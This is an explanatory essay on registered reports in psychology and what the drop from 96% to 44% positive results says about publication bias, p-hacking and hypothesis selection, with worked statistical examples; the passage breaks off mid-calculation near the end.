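# Registered reports and the drop in positive findings in psychology

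## How registered reports work and why psychology adopted them

A registered report is an article that a journal reviews and accepts before anyone knows the study's results. Psychology journals began to offer the format in 2013. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found support for the first hypothesis in 44% of registered reports in psychology, compared with 96% of standard reports, which journals review and accept after the results are known.

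### Testing a hypothesis

In an invented example, a psychologist suspects that a ten-minute walk helps people memorise words. She has half of her volunteers walk and the other half sit, then tests how many words each person recalls from a list of 30. The walkers average 15 and the sitters 13. Some gap would probably appear even if walking did nothing, because people differ and chance decides who lands in which group. So she computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if walking made no difference (the null hypothesis). By convention, psychologists call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A positive result is one that researchers report as supporting the hypothesis they tested, which usually means a significant result in the predicted direction.

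The convention sets the rate of false positives. If walking has no effect and a hundred laboratories run the study, about five will get a significant result anyway.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose walking truly adds two words, and individual scores have a standard deviation of four words. With 20 people in each group, the study has about a 34% chance of reaching significance. With 86 in each group, the chance is 90%. Studies with low power often miss real effects. The Center for Open Science also points out on its *Registered Reports* page that their positive results are less likely to be real. Imagine 200 hypotheses, half of them true. At 90% power, researchers get 90 correct positives and 5 false ones, so about one positive in 19 is false. At 34% power, they get 34 correct positives and the same 5 false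 ones, so about one in eight is false.

These sums assume that each researcher runs one test, chosen in advance, and that every result reaches print. Often neither is true.

Publication bias occurs because researchers are more likely to write up and submit positive results, and journals are more likely to accept them. If twenty laboratories test a walk that has no effect, one of them will probably find an effect by chance. If only that laboratory publishes, the literature will contain only a positive result. Coursol and Wagner reported in 1986 that, in counselling psychology, journals had accepted 80% of 106 submitted papers with significant results but only half of 28 with null results. The neuroscientist Chris Chambers, later one of the founders of the registered report, encountered the same preference in 1999, when a journal rejected his first paper. He recalls in *A vaccine against bias*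 that one reviewer wrote, "the methods are solid but the findings are not very important."

P-hacking means trying several analyses or stopping rules and reporting the one that gives a significant result. Our psychologist might measure memory for words, faces, digits, places and names. If walking affects none of them and the five measures are independent, she still has a 23% chance of getting at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁵). Or she might check the p-value five times at regular intervals as volunteers come in, and stop as soon as it drops below 0.05. That raises her false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. She can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because each choice can look sensible at the time.

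HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. Suppose the walkers do no better overall, but the women under 25 among them do. If the paper's introduction then explains why theory predicts a benefit for young women, the reader sees a confirmed prediction, even though the data suggested the idea and have not yet tested it.

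### Why psychologists grew worried

Researchers have long suspected that journals publish too many positive results. In 1959, Theodore Sterling surveyed four leading psychology journals and found that 97% of the papers that used significance tests reported a significant result. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, examined 2,434 papers from 20 disciplines that stated and tested a hypothesis, and found that 84% reported full or partial support. Space science had the lowest share, at 70.2%, and psychology and psychiatry together had the highest, at 91.5%. Fanelli suggested that researchers in "softer" fields find what they expect more often because they have more freedom in choosing hypotheses and in analysing and interpreting data. He left open how much of the difference came from the kind of hypothesis and how much from the rigour of the test.

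Some arithmetic shows why figures like these are hard to take at face value. If a share *t* of the hypotheses that researchers test is true, and every test reaches print exactly as planned, then

expected share of positive results = *t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 0.05.

With 90% power and half the hypotheses true, 47.5% of studies would be expected to produce positive results. Even if every hypothesis were true, the figure would be only 90%. A 97% success rate therefore requires almost all hypotheses to be true and almost all studies to detect real effects. In *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, Syed and Frankenhuis (2025) give three possible explanations: researchers are clairvoyant, they test only true hypotheses, or the publication system has a flaw. They favour the third and identify the flaw as publication bias.

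In *Feeling the Future*, Bem (2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants as evidence that future events can influence what people do now. The article appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in its field. In the first experiment, 100 Cornell students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. The students were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures, significantly above the 50% expected by chance, and 49.8% of the time for other pictures.

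Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results. If precognition does not exist and each experiment had a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of eight or more successes is about one in three billion. Readers who did not believe in psychic powers had to conclude that the real false-positive rate was far above 5%, even though psychologists used these methods every day. The first experiment shows where some of the flexibility in design and analysis could lie. Forty sessions used one mix of pictures and sixty used another, and the analysis split the non-erotic pictures into neutral, negative, positive and romantic ones. Bem presents the erotic pictures as the main hypothesis, and he may well have settled on them beforehand, but the article includes no dated plan that would let readers check.

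The review *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* (2025) counts Bem's article among the events that set off the replication crisis, and notes that independent teams failed to reproduce its findings. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) describe another attempt, which brought together believers and sceptics under unusually strict controls and also found no effect. Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018), a blog post since updated, quotes their conclusion that "recognized methodological biases" probably explain the earlier positive findings. An outside audit found errors in the 2023 paper, including departures from its own protocol, and the team published a correction.

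*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) was harder to dismiss as an anomaly than Bem's claim. In it, 270 researchers repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three respected psychology journals, by default choosing the last experiment in each article. They asked the original authors for materials, sent them the protocol to criticise, and registered it publicly before starting. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies but 36% of the replications. The average effect halved, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20. Results from the social psychology journal replicated in 23% of cases, and those from the cognitive psychology journal in 48%.

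The replications had an average power of 92%, so if the original effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the 97 original positive results should have been significant again. Only 35 (36%) were. The other 62 are not necessarily false, because some replications may have differed from the originals in ways that mattered, and where an original study had exaggerated a real effect, its replication had less power than planned. The teams also chose studies they could feasibly repeat, so 36% is a poor estimate for psychology as a whole. But these caveats would not explain so large a gap unless the original papers had exaggerated their effects a good deal.

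### One study, from plan to publication

Much of the trouble comes from when journals decide what to publish. Editors who have seen the results can favour exciting ones, and authors who know this have a reason to supply them. With a registered report, the journal decides before the results are known. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes the format, sets two minimum conditions: peer review must happen before anyone observes the outcomes, and the journal may not withdraw its acceptance because of them.

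Suppose our psychologist takes this route. She submits a Stage 1 manuscript containing the introduction, methods, analysis plan and any pilot results. She will recruit 172 students, 86 to a group, and exclude anyone who writes the words down. The outcome is the number of words recalled, and she will base her conclusion on a single comparison of the two group averages at the 5% significance level. She also states what she will conclude if the difference is significant and if it is not. If a decision has to depend on the data, she can register a rule for it, such as using one analysis if the scores are roughly bell-shaped and another if they are heavily skewed.

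She also has to include outcome-neutral checks, which test whether the experiment worked and must not depend on whether the hypothesis is right. If nearly everyone recalls all 30 words, the list was too easy to show any benefit of walking, a problem researchers call a ceiling effect. She might also show some words twice. People remember repeated words better, so if her volunteers do not, something is wrong with the procedure and a null result for walking would mean very little. This second kind of check, which tests for an effect already known to exist, is called a positive control.

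An editor reads the manuscript first. According to PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* guidelines, many submissions fail at this stage, often with an invitation to fix specific problems and try again. Manuscripts that pass go to reviewers. The most detailed public rules for reviewers come from PCI Registered Reports, a review platform that researchers run independently of any journal. Its reviewers may reject a plan because the question is too vague to answer, the hypothesis has no plausible rationale, the sample is too small, the quality checks are inadequate, or the analysis plan is so loose that the authors could choose between versions of it later. They cannot reject a plan because they find the question unimportant or unoriginal. Journals differ on whether importance and originality count, and on how large the sample must be. The Center for Open Science asks for at least 90% power, while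 PCI Registered Reports sets no fixed minimum but warns that weak designs are likely to fail.

Reviewers can also improve the study. One of them might notice that the walkers get fresh air as well as exercise, and ask for a treadmill. Reviewers of standard reports often make comments like this, but by then the data have been collected and an author can only mention the problem under limitations.

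If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, which means it promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. The Center for Open Science puts the average wait for a final Stage 1 decision at about nine weeks, not counting the time authors spend on revisions. The approved plan then goes into a public repository with a time stamp. PCI Registered Reports deposits the plan for its authors, who can keep it private for up to four years.

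Many psychologists preregister their studies but don't submit them as registered reports. Preregistration means recording hypotheses, methods and analyses with a time stamp before seeing the data, with or without peer review. Most people who preregister just upload a document. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) rates that practice low on control of both researcher bias and publication bias, and rates the standard registered report high on both. Nobody has to review an uploaded plan, and few if any journals require reviewers to compare it with the finished paper.

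Our psychologist collects data only at this point. If the treadmill breaks down halfway through, she must ask the editor before data collection ends whether she may use another model. The editor can approve a small change, which she then reports in the paper, but a large change sends her back to Stage 1. The editors of an early special issue of *Social Psychology* enforced the registered plans when two articles had far fewer participants than registered, and accepted the papers only after the authors had collected more data.

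Suppose the walkers recall 14.2 words and the sitters 14.0, a difference far from significant. She adds the results and a discussion to the approved text and submits it all as a Stage 2 manuscript. The introduction and hypotheses must stay as they were, except for changes of tense and corrections of plain errors, and PCI Registered Reports asks for every change to be visible. The reviewers check that the data passed the outcome-neutral checks, that she followed the protocol, and that the conclusions fit the evidence. The paper can still be rejected on any of these grounds. For instance, if the repeated words gave no advantage, a journal may decline the paper because the experiment could not have answered its question. But the reviewers may not reject it because walking made no difference, or because they have since thought of an objection to a design that they or their colleagues approved.

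That second prohibition addresses a reviewer bias that *Registered Reports* (Nosek and Lakens, 2014) calls CARKing, or critiquing after the results are known. A reviewer who dislikes a finding can nearly always think of a flaw in the method that produced it.

While looking through the data, the researcher notices that walking did seem to help the students who came in before noon. She can report this under a separate heading, such as "Exploratory analyses", with a warning that she did not plan the comparison, but she should not base her conclusions on it alone. Syed and Frankenhuis add that the abstract cannot feature an exploratory finding and leave out the registered one. The paper must report the registered comparison unless she, the reviewers and the editor all agree that the planned analysis was badly flawed, which is rare. Even then, the paper must say what she had planned and why she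 dropped it.

She could also withdraw the paper. PCI Registered Reports would then make her plan and the reason for the withdrawal public, so there would be a record of the study even if its results were disappointing.

Registered reports can also use existing data. PCI Registered Reports accepts plans for analysing such data if the authors don't already know the answer, and grades the plans by how much of the data the authors have seen. The highest grade is for authors who can prove they have had no access to the data. Authors who have seen the key variables but have not run the proposed analysis get the lowest grade, and usually have to take extra precautions, such as using a stricter significance threshold or an analyst who works blind.

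### Origin and spread

The idea is much older than the replication crisis. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed "a system for evaluating research based only on the procedures employed", under which editors who had judged a procedure sound could not later reject the study because of its results. Others made similar suggestions in the 1970s and 1980s, and a parapsychology journal used such a format from 1976, but mainstream journals did not adopt it. In medicine, researchers instead had to register clinical trials in public databases, with no promise that journals would publish the results.

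In 2012 two journals, *Cortex* and *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, independently proposed the format in its present form. Both launched it in 2013, as did *Social Psychology*, where Nosek and Lakens edited a special issue consisting entirely of preregistered replications. They received 36 preliminary proposals, encouraged 24, accepted 14 after review, and requested a second attempt at one of the accepted replications. For each proposal they invited at least one of the original authors to review it, if any were living, and most of those invited did so. The original authors, who had the most to lose, could therefore influence the design before anyone knew the results. One problem was that some reviewers called a replication unimportant because insiders already knew the original result was unreliable, though nobody had said so in print.

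*Royal Society Open Science* extended the format beyond psychology and neuroscience, and journals such as *Nature Human Behaviour* and *PLOS Biology* followed. Chambers (2021) listed three problems that came with this spread: inconsistent editorial standards, inconsistent rules on making the approved plans public, and publishers' continued power over which registered reports were published. PCI Registered Reports was created to address these problems. It reviews both stages itself and posts the reviews and its recommendation on its website. Authors can then submit the finished paper to a journal, and some journals have agreed to accept it without further review.

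*Registered report adoption in academic journals* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found 278 journals that offered registered reports as a regular option in July 2023, still a tiny portion of all academic journals. The Center for Open Science lists more than 300, but its list includes some that used the format only for a single special issue. Syed and Frankenhuis gave the same figure in September 2025 and said that most of the journals were in psychology.

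By about 2021, more than 300 journals had adopted registered reports, but only 94 had published any completed ones, for a total of 591 articles. Montoya, Krenzer and Fossum (2021), in *Opening the Door to Registered Reports*, also noted signs that authors were submitting relatively few. Binney and colleagues examined the editorial records at *Cortex* and found that even there, registered reports made up only about a tenth of the research articles accepted between 2018 and 2022.

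## The case that the drop shows how much bias the format removes

By late 2018, psychologists had published enough registered reports to test a prediction about the format. If authors and journals had been holding back negative results, studies that journals accepted before the results existed should report negative results much more often. Some researchers go further and use the size of the difference to measure bias. A registered report leaves little room for publication bias, p-hacking or HARKing, so if it otherwise resembles a standard report, the difference between the two success rates shows how much those practices raise the rate in the standard literature.

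### Two counts of early registered reports

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard reports. They used the method from Fanelli's 2010 survey to find standard reports that tested hypotheses, searching for the phrase "test* the hypothes*", where each asterisk stands for any ending. O'Mahony (2023) adds in a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, that both groups date from 2013 to 2018 but were not matched by journal or topic.

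For each article, the team recorded whether the data supported the first hypothesis. The published percentages correspond to 146 of the 152 standard reports (96%) and 31 of the 71 registered reports (44%). The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, run from about 92% to 98% for standard reports and from about 33% to 55% for registered reports. These ranges are far apart, so luck in sampling cannot explain the gap. The data did not support the first hypothesis in 56% of registered reports and 4% of standard ones, a fourteenfold difference.

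Many early registered reports repeated older studies, but failed replications did not lower the average success rate much. According to O'Mahony, the success rate of the registered reports is between 43% and 50%, depending on whether one includes the replications.

The 96% is also not peculiar to this sample, since Sterling and Fanelli found rates close to that in their surveys. O'Mahony cites Vasilev's 2013 survey of European psychology journals, in which 95.4% of articles supported at least one hypothesis and 73% supported every hypothesis they tested.

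Allen and Mehler (2019), in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, counted every hypothesis instead of only the first. They analyzed 113 registered reports from a list of 127 in psychology and biomedicine and found 296 separate hypotheses. The data did not support 60.5% of them, including 66.0% of the 153 hypotheses in replications and 54.5% of the 143 in original research.

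The two counts probably share many articles. Allen and Mehler used a list that the Center for Open Science compiled in September 2018, and O'Mahony notes that most early studies of the format relied on the Center's collection. The second count is therefore more useful for showing that the low success rate does not depend on looking only at first hypotheses than for confirming that rate in a new sample.

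Allen and Mehler (2019) compared their 60.5% null rate for hypotheses in registered reports with earlier estimates that 5% to 20% of findings in the traditional literature are null, rather than collecting standard reports themselves. In a later *Correction*, they replaced the references for that range with a 2012 survey by Fanelli and a 2018 study of p-values in leading science journals. Neither is a close match for a count of hypotheses in registered reports. Allen and Mehler also tested their figure against a more generous 30%, and the difference was still far too large to blame on chance.

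They suggested that the gap could be used to estimate the "file drawer problem", the stock of negative results that researchers never publish. Scheel and colleagues were more careful, calling a reduction in publication bias, in false positives, or in both "a plausible factor".

### What an honest 96% would take

Without bias, the expected share of positive results is *t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 0.05, where *t* is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. To reach 96%, researchers would need at least 96% power even if every hypothesis were true. With perfect power, about 95.8% of the hypotheses would still have to be true.

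Average power in psychology seems to be far below that level. Van Aert and van Assen (2017), in *Examining reproducibility in psychology*, cite two estimates of it, 35% and 47%. At 47% power, psychologists would get positive results less than half the time even if every hypothesis they tested were true.

A rate of 44% needs no such feats. Suppose that the registered reports had 90% power, which the Center for Open Science recommends as a minimum. Then

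0.44 = *t* × 0.90 + (1 − *t*) × 0.05,

which gives *t* = 0.39 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.46. Psychologists whose hunches were right a little under half the time would produce 44% positive results with no bias at all. This is an illustration, since nobody knows the true average power of these studies and some journals set no minimum.

If standard reports tested the same mix of hypotheses with 50% power, slightly above the higher of the two estimates, the expected share of positive results would be 0.46 × 0.50 + 0.54 × 0.05, or about 26%.

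Registered reports tend to have larger samples and so more power. Other things being equal, they should have a higher rate of positive results than standard reports, but their rate is less than half as high (44% compared with 96%). If the assumptions are roughly right, this drop understates the bias, because unbiased reporting of the standard studies would have given only 26% positive results.

A filter that turned 26% positive results into 96% would have to remove almost all negative studies. Among 1,000 of these standard studies, about 257 would be positive and 743 negative. If all the positive studies were published, they would make up 96% of the published total only if about 11 negative studies were published too. A negative study would then have a 1.4% chance of publication, and a positive one would be about 70 times as likely to be published.

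The figure of 70 is fragile because only six standard reports in the sample failed to support their first hypothesis. If the true success rate of standard reports were 92%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the ratio would be about 33, and at 98% it would be about 142. Even a ratio of 33 would mean severe filtering.

### What p-hacking would change

In the case described so far, each researcher runs one planned test, and bias enters only through selection, when someone decides whether to publish the result. In practice, many researchers also change the result itself. O'Mahony cites a 2012 survey of psychologists by John and colleagues, in which almost 56% of respondents admitted collecting more data after checking whether a result was significant. About 38% had decided whether to exclude data after seeing how the exclusion would affect the result, and almost 46% had selectively reported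 studies that "worked". Fiedler and Schwarz criticised that survey in 2016, and got lower rates when they asked separately how often people did these things.

P-hacking turns negative results into positive ones, so weaker selection is enough to explain the share of positive results in the literature. Suppose that, with some flexible analysis, researchers get positive results for 80% of true hypotheses instead of 50%, and for 30% of false ones instead of 5%. The share of positive results before selection then rises from 26% to 53%, and selection needs to favour positive results by a factor of only 21.

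At the extreme, p-hacking alone could produce the 96% positive rate, even if no studies were suppressed. This would happen if every true hypothesis and 93% of false ones came out positive. The table compares these cases and two others that vary only the power. Every row assumes that 46% of hypotheses are true and that 96% of published results are positive.

| Assumption about standard reports | Positive results before selection | How many times likelier a positive result must be to reach print | Share of published positive results that are false |
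|---|---|---|---|
| 90% power, no p-hacking | 44% | 31 | 6% |
| 50% power, no p-hacking | 26% | 70 | 11% |
| 35% power, no p-hacking | 19% | 104 | 14% |
| Moderate p-hacking | 53% | 21 | 31% |
| P-hacking alone | 96% | 1 | 52% |

The last column matters most to a reader. P-hacking makes an individual positive result less likely to be true, while selection only hides failures. A 96% success rate could occur in a literature where one in nine positive results is false or in one where half are, and the comparison with registered reports can't be used to determine which is the case.

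HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) doesn't fit the formula. It can produce a 100% success rate with no unpublished studies, and it leaves no meaningful value to enter for the share of true hypotheses.

### Estimates that do not use registered reports

A factor of 70 seems very large, so estimates of the filter made in other ways are a useful check. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, used the replications that the Open Science Collaboration published in 2015. If two teams run identical studies and one gets a strong result while the other gets a weak one, only chance decides which team went first. So if every result were published, a strong original followed by a weak replication would be exactly as common as a weak original followed by a strong replication.

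In psychology's published record, the first pattern is common and the second is rare. The Collaboration reported its replications whatever they showed, so the imbalance must come from selection among the original studies, and its size reveals how strong the selection was. (The full method also allows for replications with larger samples than the originals.)

Andrews and Kasy applied this method to the 73 studies with suitable statistics. They estimated that a result significant at the 5% level was over 100 times as likely to be published as one that was not significant even at the 10% level, and nearly five times as likely as one significant at 10% but not at 5%. A second method, which uses only the original studies and compares large ones with small ones, puts the first ratio at about 60. Both estimates of that ratio have wide margins of error. When Andrews and Kasy corrected the original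 results for this selection, the number of studies whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero fell from 62 to 28.

Their "selection" includes both editors' decisions and authors' choices about what to write up. It also covers some p-hacking, since a researcher who runs several independent analyses and submits only the significant one has the same effect on the published record.

Ingre and Nilsonne (2018), in *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research*, worked backwards from the Collaboration's 36% replication rate. They considered it plausible that 5% to 20% of the tested hypotheses were true. To match the replication rate, the original studies would then need average power of 48% to 75%, and only 8% to 14% of their tests would have come out positive. To produce a literature with 90% positive results, researchers must have obtained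 55 to 98 negative results for each one they published. Ingre and Nilsonne stress that they cannot say how much of this came from editors, file drawers or p-hacking.

These estimates support the claim that the filter is strong, but they are close to 70 partly by luck. Ingre and Nilsonne assumed a success rate below 96%, which lowers the ratio, and a share of true hypotheses far below 46%, which raises it. Both pairs of authors also used the same set of replications, so their estimates are not independent.

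### The 2026 replication project

In April 2026, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues published a larger set of replications in *Nature*, titled *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They tested 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers appeared in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, so they overlap in time with the standard reports that Scheel's team sampled. The work was part of a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The replicators used the original materials where they could, and they preregistered their plans and had them peer-reviewed before starting.

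About half of the claims replicated, meaning they produced a significant result in the original direction. The rate was 49.3% when the team weighted each paper equally and 55.1% when it weighted each claim equally. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Among the 58 psychology papers, 49.0% replicated and the median effect fell from 0.29 to 0.11.

The project also provides a check on the success rate of standard reports. In a subsample of 200 papers, the team recorded every claim, significant or not, and estimated that 89.6% of 3,066 claims were significant. The rate was this high even though the team did not use a search phrase or look only at first hypotheses, but these papers came from across the social sciences.

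If psychologists had reached 96% positive results only by choosing good hypotheses and testing them well, repeats of the same studies would succeed about 96% of the time. In the 2026 replications by Tyner and colleagues, about half did. They warn that a failed replication does not prove the original claim wrong, since replications can fail for reasons of their own. They also completed replications for only 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, partly according to what was feasible. Across 13 ways of judging success, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, so even the highest figure, which comes from a method that pools the replication with the original result, was well below 96%.

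Low power in the replications does not explain the shortfall well. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original, but the real effects may be smaller, because significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate them. At 50% power, selection for significance alone inflates the average published effect by about 40%, so the real effect would be about 70% of the reported one. Even so, the median replication with newly collected data had 94.5% power to detect an effect three-quarters as large as the original, so a typical replication would probably have detected the smaller effect too.

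*Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) makes a separate objection, that publication bias against null results is unlikely to explain low replication rates. Replicators usually choose significant findings, and these would replicate just as rarely if journals had also published every null result. So the 49% replication rate does not directly measure the strength of that bias. The case made here still holds, because it uses the low rate only as evidence about the original studies. The rate suggests that they had too little power, or tested too many false hypotheses, to produce 96% positive results honestly, in which case something else must have produced the excess.

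The replication rate also helps distinguish the cases in the table. Suppose that replications detect 95% of real effects and that false claims replicate 2.5% of the time by chance. With 50% power and no p-hacking, 85% of published positive results should replicate. With moderate p-hacking, 67% should, and with p-hacking alone, 47%. The rate for psychology was 49%, which does not fit the simplest explanation, that standard reports test the same hypotheses as registered reports and journals merely leave out the failures.

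One way to repair it is to assume a great deal of p-hacking. Another is to assume, as Ingre and Nilsonne do, that standard reports test far fewer true hypotheses. If only 10% were true, at 50% power and without p-hacking, about 51% of positive results would replicate, but a positive result would need to be roughly 230 times as likely to be published as a negative one. Both explanations could well be partly right, and some replications may have failed because they differed from the originals in ways that mattered.

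Both repairs imply a large bias, but the second makes the drop an unreliable measure of it. If 46% of the hypotheses in registered reports are true and only 10% of those in standard reports are, then authors bring hypotheses that are more likely to be true to the new format, and the drop from 96% to 44% understates the bias. If authors instead use registered reports for their riskier ideas, the drop exaggerates the bias.

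## The case that the drop has other causes or means less than it seems

Authors chose which ideas to submit as registered reports, and journals chose whether to offer the format, so the drop in positive findings from 96% to 44% may partly reflect those choices. Some critics accept that registered reports reduce biased reporting, but doubt that psychologists can learn much about their theories from the results.

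### Riskier hypotheses

O’Mahony mentions speculation that researchers use registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. They would have good reason to, because in-principle acceptance guarantees an article whatever the result, while a standard report of a failed idea may be hard to publish. A researcher who is sure of her hypothesis gains little from the guarantee, and Stage 1 review still takes weeks or months. If researchers do choose the format this way, registered reports have fewer positive findings partly because their hypotheses are less likely to be true.

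The formula for the expected share of positive results, *t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 0.05, shows how far this could go. Suppose that 90% of the hypotheses in standard reports are true and that the studies have 90% power. Then

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.815,

so an unbiased standard literature would contain 81.5% positive results. The better hypotheses would account for 37.5 of the 52 percentage points between the two formats, which is most of the gap. They would not produce a rate of 96%. For that, positive results would still have to be about five times as likely as negative ones to reach print.

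| Share of hypotheses in standard reports that are true | Positive results at 90% power | Times likelier a positive result must be to reach print | Positive results at 50% power | Times likelier a positive result must be to reach print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (same as registered reports) | 44% | 31 | 26% | 70 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 5 | 45.5% | 29 |
| 100% | 90% | 3 | 50% | 24 |

The objection holds only if studies have high power as well as good hypotheses, and the two estimates of average power in psychology cited earlier were only 35% and 47%. At 50% power, a literature in which 90% of hypotheses were true would produce 45.5% positive results, about the same as the registered reports. Weaker tests would cancel out the advantage of safer hypotheses, and bias would have to explain nearly all of the gap.

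The formula itself can be challenged, because it assumes that hypotheses are either true or false and that every study has the same chance of detecting a true one. In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) point out that researchers could only design studies that way if they already knew the size of each effect. In their model, effects vary in size and the chance of a significant result can lie anywhere from 5% to 100%. They fitted the model to 16 collections of results, covering about 180,000 studies in psychology, medicine, economics and other fields, and estimated how often results would be significant if significance did not affect what was published. The estimates ranged from 28% to 52%. In one sample of claims from the social and behavioural sciences, the share of significant results fell from 87% to an estimated 47%.

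The 44% for registered reports falls within that range, though it is the share of hypotheses supported, while the model's range is for significant results. On these figures, registered reports look much like ordinary research without the filter, and there is no need to assume that their hypotheses were unusually risky. The hypotheses may still have been somewhat riskier, since registered reports had larger samples, which should have put them towards the top of the range or above it. Van Zwet and colleagues also warn that their correction is too simple to measure publication bias reliably.

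Registered reports may also select for more plausible hypotheses. Some Stage 1 reviewers can reject a hypothesis that has no plausible rationale, and researchers may not want to collect a large sample to test an idea they doubt. Experts could check this directly by rating the plausibility of hypotheses from both formats, without knowing the results or which format each came from.

Even if standard reports do test safer hypotheses, that is a mixed defence of those reports. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* relays the complaint that some psychological theories inspire hypotheses that are trivial or logically self-evident. A psychologist who predicts that people will recall more words from a list they have read than from one they haven't will almost always be right. If the literature were full of such predictions, researchers could honestly report a very high success rate,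 but readers would learn very little.

### Replications

Many early registered reports were replications, which may also lower the success rate, because researchers often choose to repeat findings that they or their colleagues distrust. A failed replication counts against the original paper and may be a poor guide to how often new ideas fail in registered reports.

Replications account for only a small part of the drop. Without them, the positive rate among registered reports rises from about 43% to 50%, which still leaves a gap of 46 points.

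Replications also have an advantage as evidence because they test the same hypotheses as the original studies, so bolder hypotheses can't explain their lower success rate. The remaining worry is that replicators pick the least reliable findings. The 2026 replication project reduces that worry somewhat, since it drew on a wide range of journals and about half of its psychology papers still failed to replicate.

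### Careful authors and strict journals

O'Mahony suggests that registered reports may appeal to researchers who are more conscientious about rigour. Such researchers might report more negative results wherever they published. The journals may differ as well, since only three of those in the comparison by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens supplied both registered and standard reports. Journals that offer registered reports may also require open data or follow other transparency rules, which might reduce positive results in their standard reports too. The 52-point gap would then partly reflect differences between journals' rules rather than the effect of the format.

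Differences between journals are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since O'Mahony compared registered reports with standard reports from the same journals and period and still found a large gap. It is harder to rule out that researchers who choose registered reports would have had fewer positive results anyway. Suppose that 70% of their results would have been positive in standard reports. The format would then be responsible for 26 of the 52 points, and the researchers' own habits for the other 26.

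The careful habits of researchers who volunteer for registered reports would lower the positive rate mainly by keeping them from p-hacking, HARKing and leaving negative results unpublished. Careful researchers also tend to run larger studies, which detect more real effects and so raise the rate. If they still get far fewer positive results than other researchers, that suggests bias in the others' work. Selection among authors does weaken the claim that the format caused the whole drop. It also makes it hard to predict what would happen if journals made registered reports compulsory. Less careful authors have more bias to remove, so their positive rate might fall further than the volunteers' did.

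### How the coders counted

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens acknowledged a problem with their decision to count only the first hypothesis in each paper. Researchers writing a standard report already know their results and can put a successful hypothesis first, whereas those writing a registered report fix the order in advance. The count could therefore overstate the share of positive results in standard reports.

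The choice of which hypothesis to code in each article could not inflate the success rate of standard articles enough to explain the gap. In Vasilev's survey, 73% of articles supported every hypothesis, so even a coder who deliberately picked the least successful hypothesis in each article would have found a success rate of 73%. O'Mahony counted every hypothesis and still found support for only about half of those in registered reports.

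A related complaint is that the team found standard reports by searching for a phrase, and researchers who use that phrase may not be typical of everyone who tests a hypothesis. But the 2026 project used no such phrase and found a rate of positive findings nearly as high.

The coders also knew which articles were registered reports. If they expected more failures there, they may have read ambiguous results as failures. Blinding them would have been difficult, because a registered report mentions its approved plan throughout and someone would have had to black out much of the text. O'Mahony had the same limitation, so her data do not show whether expectations biased the coding.

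The coders judged that 40 of the 71 registered reports did not support their first hypothesis. If they were wrong about 10 of the 40, the true success rate would be 58%. For the rate to reach 96%, they would have to have been wrong about 37. Errors on that scale are hard to believe if the articles made clear what would count as support, but often they did not.

### Vague hypotheses and weak theory

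Anne Scheel, who led the comparison, has since argued in *Why most psychological research findings are not even wrong* (2022) that most claims in the psychological literature are so underspecified that attempts to test them are bound to fail. She warns researchers who study science itself against treating that literature as a collection of well-defined claims. The warning applies to both success rates, since coders had to decide what each paper's claim was and whether the data supported it.

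O’Mahony found hypotheses no easier to identify in registered reports than in standard ones. She had expected registered reports to do better on this measure, since reviewers examine their hypotheses before the study begins. One explanation she offers is that HARKing makes standard reports look clearer than they really are, because an author who writes the hypothesis after seeing the results can word it to fit them exactly. The other possibility is that pre-study review doesn't make hypotheses much clearer.

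The psychologist whose walkers recalled hardly more words than her sitters might say that ten minutes was too short, that students are already alert enough, or that walking helps people remember events but not word lists. Her theory is compatible with all of these explanations because she never specified how much walking matters, for whom, or for what kind of memory. Under her registered plan, she must report that the test failed, but she can still keep the theory.

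Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020), in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses*, use an idea from the psychologist Paul Meehl to explain why a failed prediction is hard to interpret. Meehl called the route from a theory to a statistical prediction a "derivation chain". Besides the theory, the chain includes assumptions about what the concepts mean, how to measure them, how one thing causes another, and under what conditions. When a prediction fails, at least one link is wrong (unless the failure is a fluke), but the result doesn't show which one.

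Suppose the psychologist gives her theory a 50% chance of being right. Her test also depends on five other assumptions, each with an independent 80% chance of holding, so all five hold only 33% of the time. If the theory is right and all five hold, the study has 90% power. Otherwise it produces a positive result only by chance, 5% of the time. The probability of a null result if the theory is right is therefore

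0.33 × 0.10 + 0.67 × 0.95 ≈ 0.67,

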